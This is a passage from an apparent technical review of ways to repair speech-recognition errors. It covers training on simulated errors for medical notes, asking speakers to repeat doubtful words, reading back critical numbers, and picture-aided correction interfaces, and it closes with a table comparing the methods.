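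The simulated errors had about the same effect as real ones. When Llama-3-8B summarised real transcripts from wav2vec 2.0, its F1 for medical terms was 17.0. The score was 17.4 with errors that Llama-3-8B had simulated and 11.2 with randomly chosen errors.

Three language models were then trained on 1,000 artificial dialogues to write medical notes, and tested on recogniser transcripts of 57 mock consultations. The table shows their F1 scores for medical terms.

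| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| Clean dialogues | 20.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 |
| Clean dialogues and simulated errors (best result) | 22.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| None, with the transcript corrected first | 15.3 | 17.9 | 19.0 |

The largest gain over the untrained model was 16.4%, for Mistral. Correcting the transcript first made the notes worse, probably because the corrector, Llama-3-8B, was too small for the task and added medical terms of its own.

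The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Binici and colleagues tried three amounts of simulated data and reported the best for each model, and because they took their examples of real errors from the same consultations as the test. The scores are also low throughout. In a preliminary test, untrained Llama and Mistral scored 22.1 and 24.5 even with perfect transcripts, so recognition errors were not the main obstacle to a good note.

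This training can teach a model that "tie-and-all" probably means Tylenol, but not whether "fifty milligrams" should be "fifteen" when both doses are plausible. Because inserted drugs and symptoms are banned, the training also includes no examples of the invented medications that Adedeji and colleagues found.

### Asking the speaker to repeat

The speaker is often the only one who knows the right word, but frequent questions are annoying, so a system needs a threshold for deciding when to ask. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) attaches a small network to a recogniser that transcribes speech as it arrives. After each token, the network estimates the probability that hearing the words again under better conditions would correct an error.

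The network was trained on meetings and dinner parties recorded both by distant microphones and by a microphone close to each speaker. The same recogniser transcribed both recordings, and the transcripts were compared to find where they differed. If the recogniser writes "to" for "two" even with the close microphone, the network learns not to ask the speaker to repeat the word, because repeating it wouldn't help.

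The system asks about a group of words when the expected number of corrections exceeds the cost of the question, which is roughly

cost of an interruption + cost per repeated word × number of words

Suppose a system assigns a penalty of 1 to interrupting the speaker, the same as for one wrong word, and 0.1 to each word the speaker has to repeat. Asking for four words then has a penalty of 1.4. If the probabilities of correcting those words are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected number of corrections is 2. This is more than 1.4, so the system should ask. It names the words on either side of the doubtful passage and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. A language model then replaces only that passage, so it can't introduce errors into the rest of the transcript.

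A stricter threshold leads to fewer pointless questions but misses more errors. On recorded meetings, the network found 62% of the wrong tokens when half of the tokens it flagged were wrong, but only 33% when 70% of them were. A simpler method that relied on the recogniser's uncertainty found only 4% when 70% of its flagged tokens were wrong, so the recogniser's uncertainty was not especially high for most of the errors.

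The questions removed 23% of word errors in the meetings when a synthetic voice gave the answers, and 16% when the answers came from the close microphone. Using a language model to correct a list of five candidate transcripts, without questions, removed 6%. But the larger gains required about five interruptions a minute, which few people would tolerate, and twenty repeated words a minute. Removing more errors than the language model took roughly two interruptions a minute, which is still a lot for a meeting.

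No real speaker answered these questions, and people may rephrase what they said or lose their train of thought. Parashar and colleagues also warn that people with accents the recogniser handles badly could be interrupted more often, though they haven't measured this.

### Reading back the words that matter

The rule above treats all words alike, but a wrong amount in a payment does far more harm than a missing "the". If *p* is the probability that a word is wrong, *L* the loss if it is and *c* the annoyance of asking, in the same units, the system should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*. Sending fifty dollars instead of fifteen costs the user 35 dollars. If a question is as annoying as losing ten cents, the system should ask whenever such an error is more than 0.3% likely. Recognisers are seldom that accurate on numbers, so it makes sense to confirm every amount, as SpeakPay does, not just those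 that seem doubtful.

Reading a word back to the user doesn't catch every error. "Fifteen" and "fifty" can sound alike from a loudspeaker too, so reading out the digits as "one, five" would probably be safer. Some errors can be seen on a screen but not heard. If a recogniser turns "move to Files" into "move two files", the two sound the same when read aloud, and the user will confirm the wrong one.

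Displaying the transcript works only if people notice the error. Highlighting doubtful words could help, but in a 2008 experiment by Vertanen and Kristensson, it helped only when the recogniser's confidence was accurate. People tended to trust the highlighting even when it was wrong. *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors* (Hernandez, Luna and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and proposes an interface that adds small pictures. For a doubtful word in French or Spanish, the interface would show the recogniser's alternatives, replay that part of the recording, and display a picture of the word if a reviewer had approved one.

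Pictures suit some words much better than others. In French, *sans* (without), *sang* (blood) and *cent* (hundred) sound the same, but only blood is easy to draw. If the screen shows a drop of blood beside *sang* and nothing beside the other alternatives, people may choose *sang* because of the picture. Hernandez and colleagues may therefore show pictures only when every alternative has one. They also point out that a picture can show the right topic but the wrong number. For negations and words about time, the interface would usually offer only text and replay.

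The paper describes a planned experiment and has no results yet. Participants will see the first transcript alone, the transcript with alternatives, or the transcript with alternatives and pictures. The researchers will count separately how often people fix an error and how often they replace a correct word with a wrong one. Most of the studies above would have been more informative if they had also counted these separately.

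### What each method needs and what it misses

| Method | What it needs | Errors it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by a language model | A capable model that knows the language and subject, and preferably several candidates | Wrong words that fit the sentence, especially if every candidate contains them |
| Lip reading | A clear view of the mouth and a good lip reader for the language | Words that look alike on the lips |
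| Context from video or a picture | Images related to what the speaker is saying | Prices, doses and other details that the images don't show |
| Training on simulated errors | Examples of the recogniser's real errors and a model that the developer can train | Plausible wrong words, and kinds of error missing from the simulation |
| Asking for a repetition | A speaker who is still present and a good estimate of doubt | Errors the system doesn't flag, and words that sound the same |
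| Reading back or displaying critical words | An attentive user and a way to pick out those words | Errors in other words, and homophones if the system only speaks |

The available repairs often depend on the application. Nobody can question the speakers in an old recording, and a telephone service has no video. When "fifteen" is misheard as "fifty" and nothing else in the conversation shows which is right, asking the user to confirm the number is the most dependable remedy.

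When a system can both ask the user and correct the transcript with a language model, it helps to ask first. If the recogniser produces five candidate transcripts that disagree about a number, for example, the language model turns them into one fluent sentence that no longer shows the disagreement. A system that asks before this step can use the disagreement to choose its question, then give the speaker's answer to the language model.
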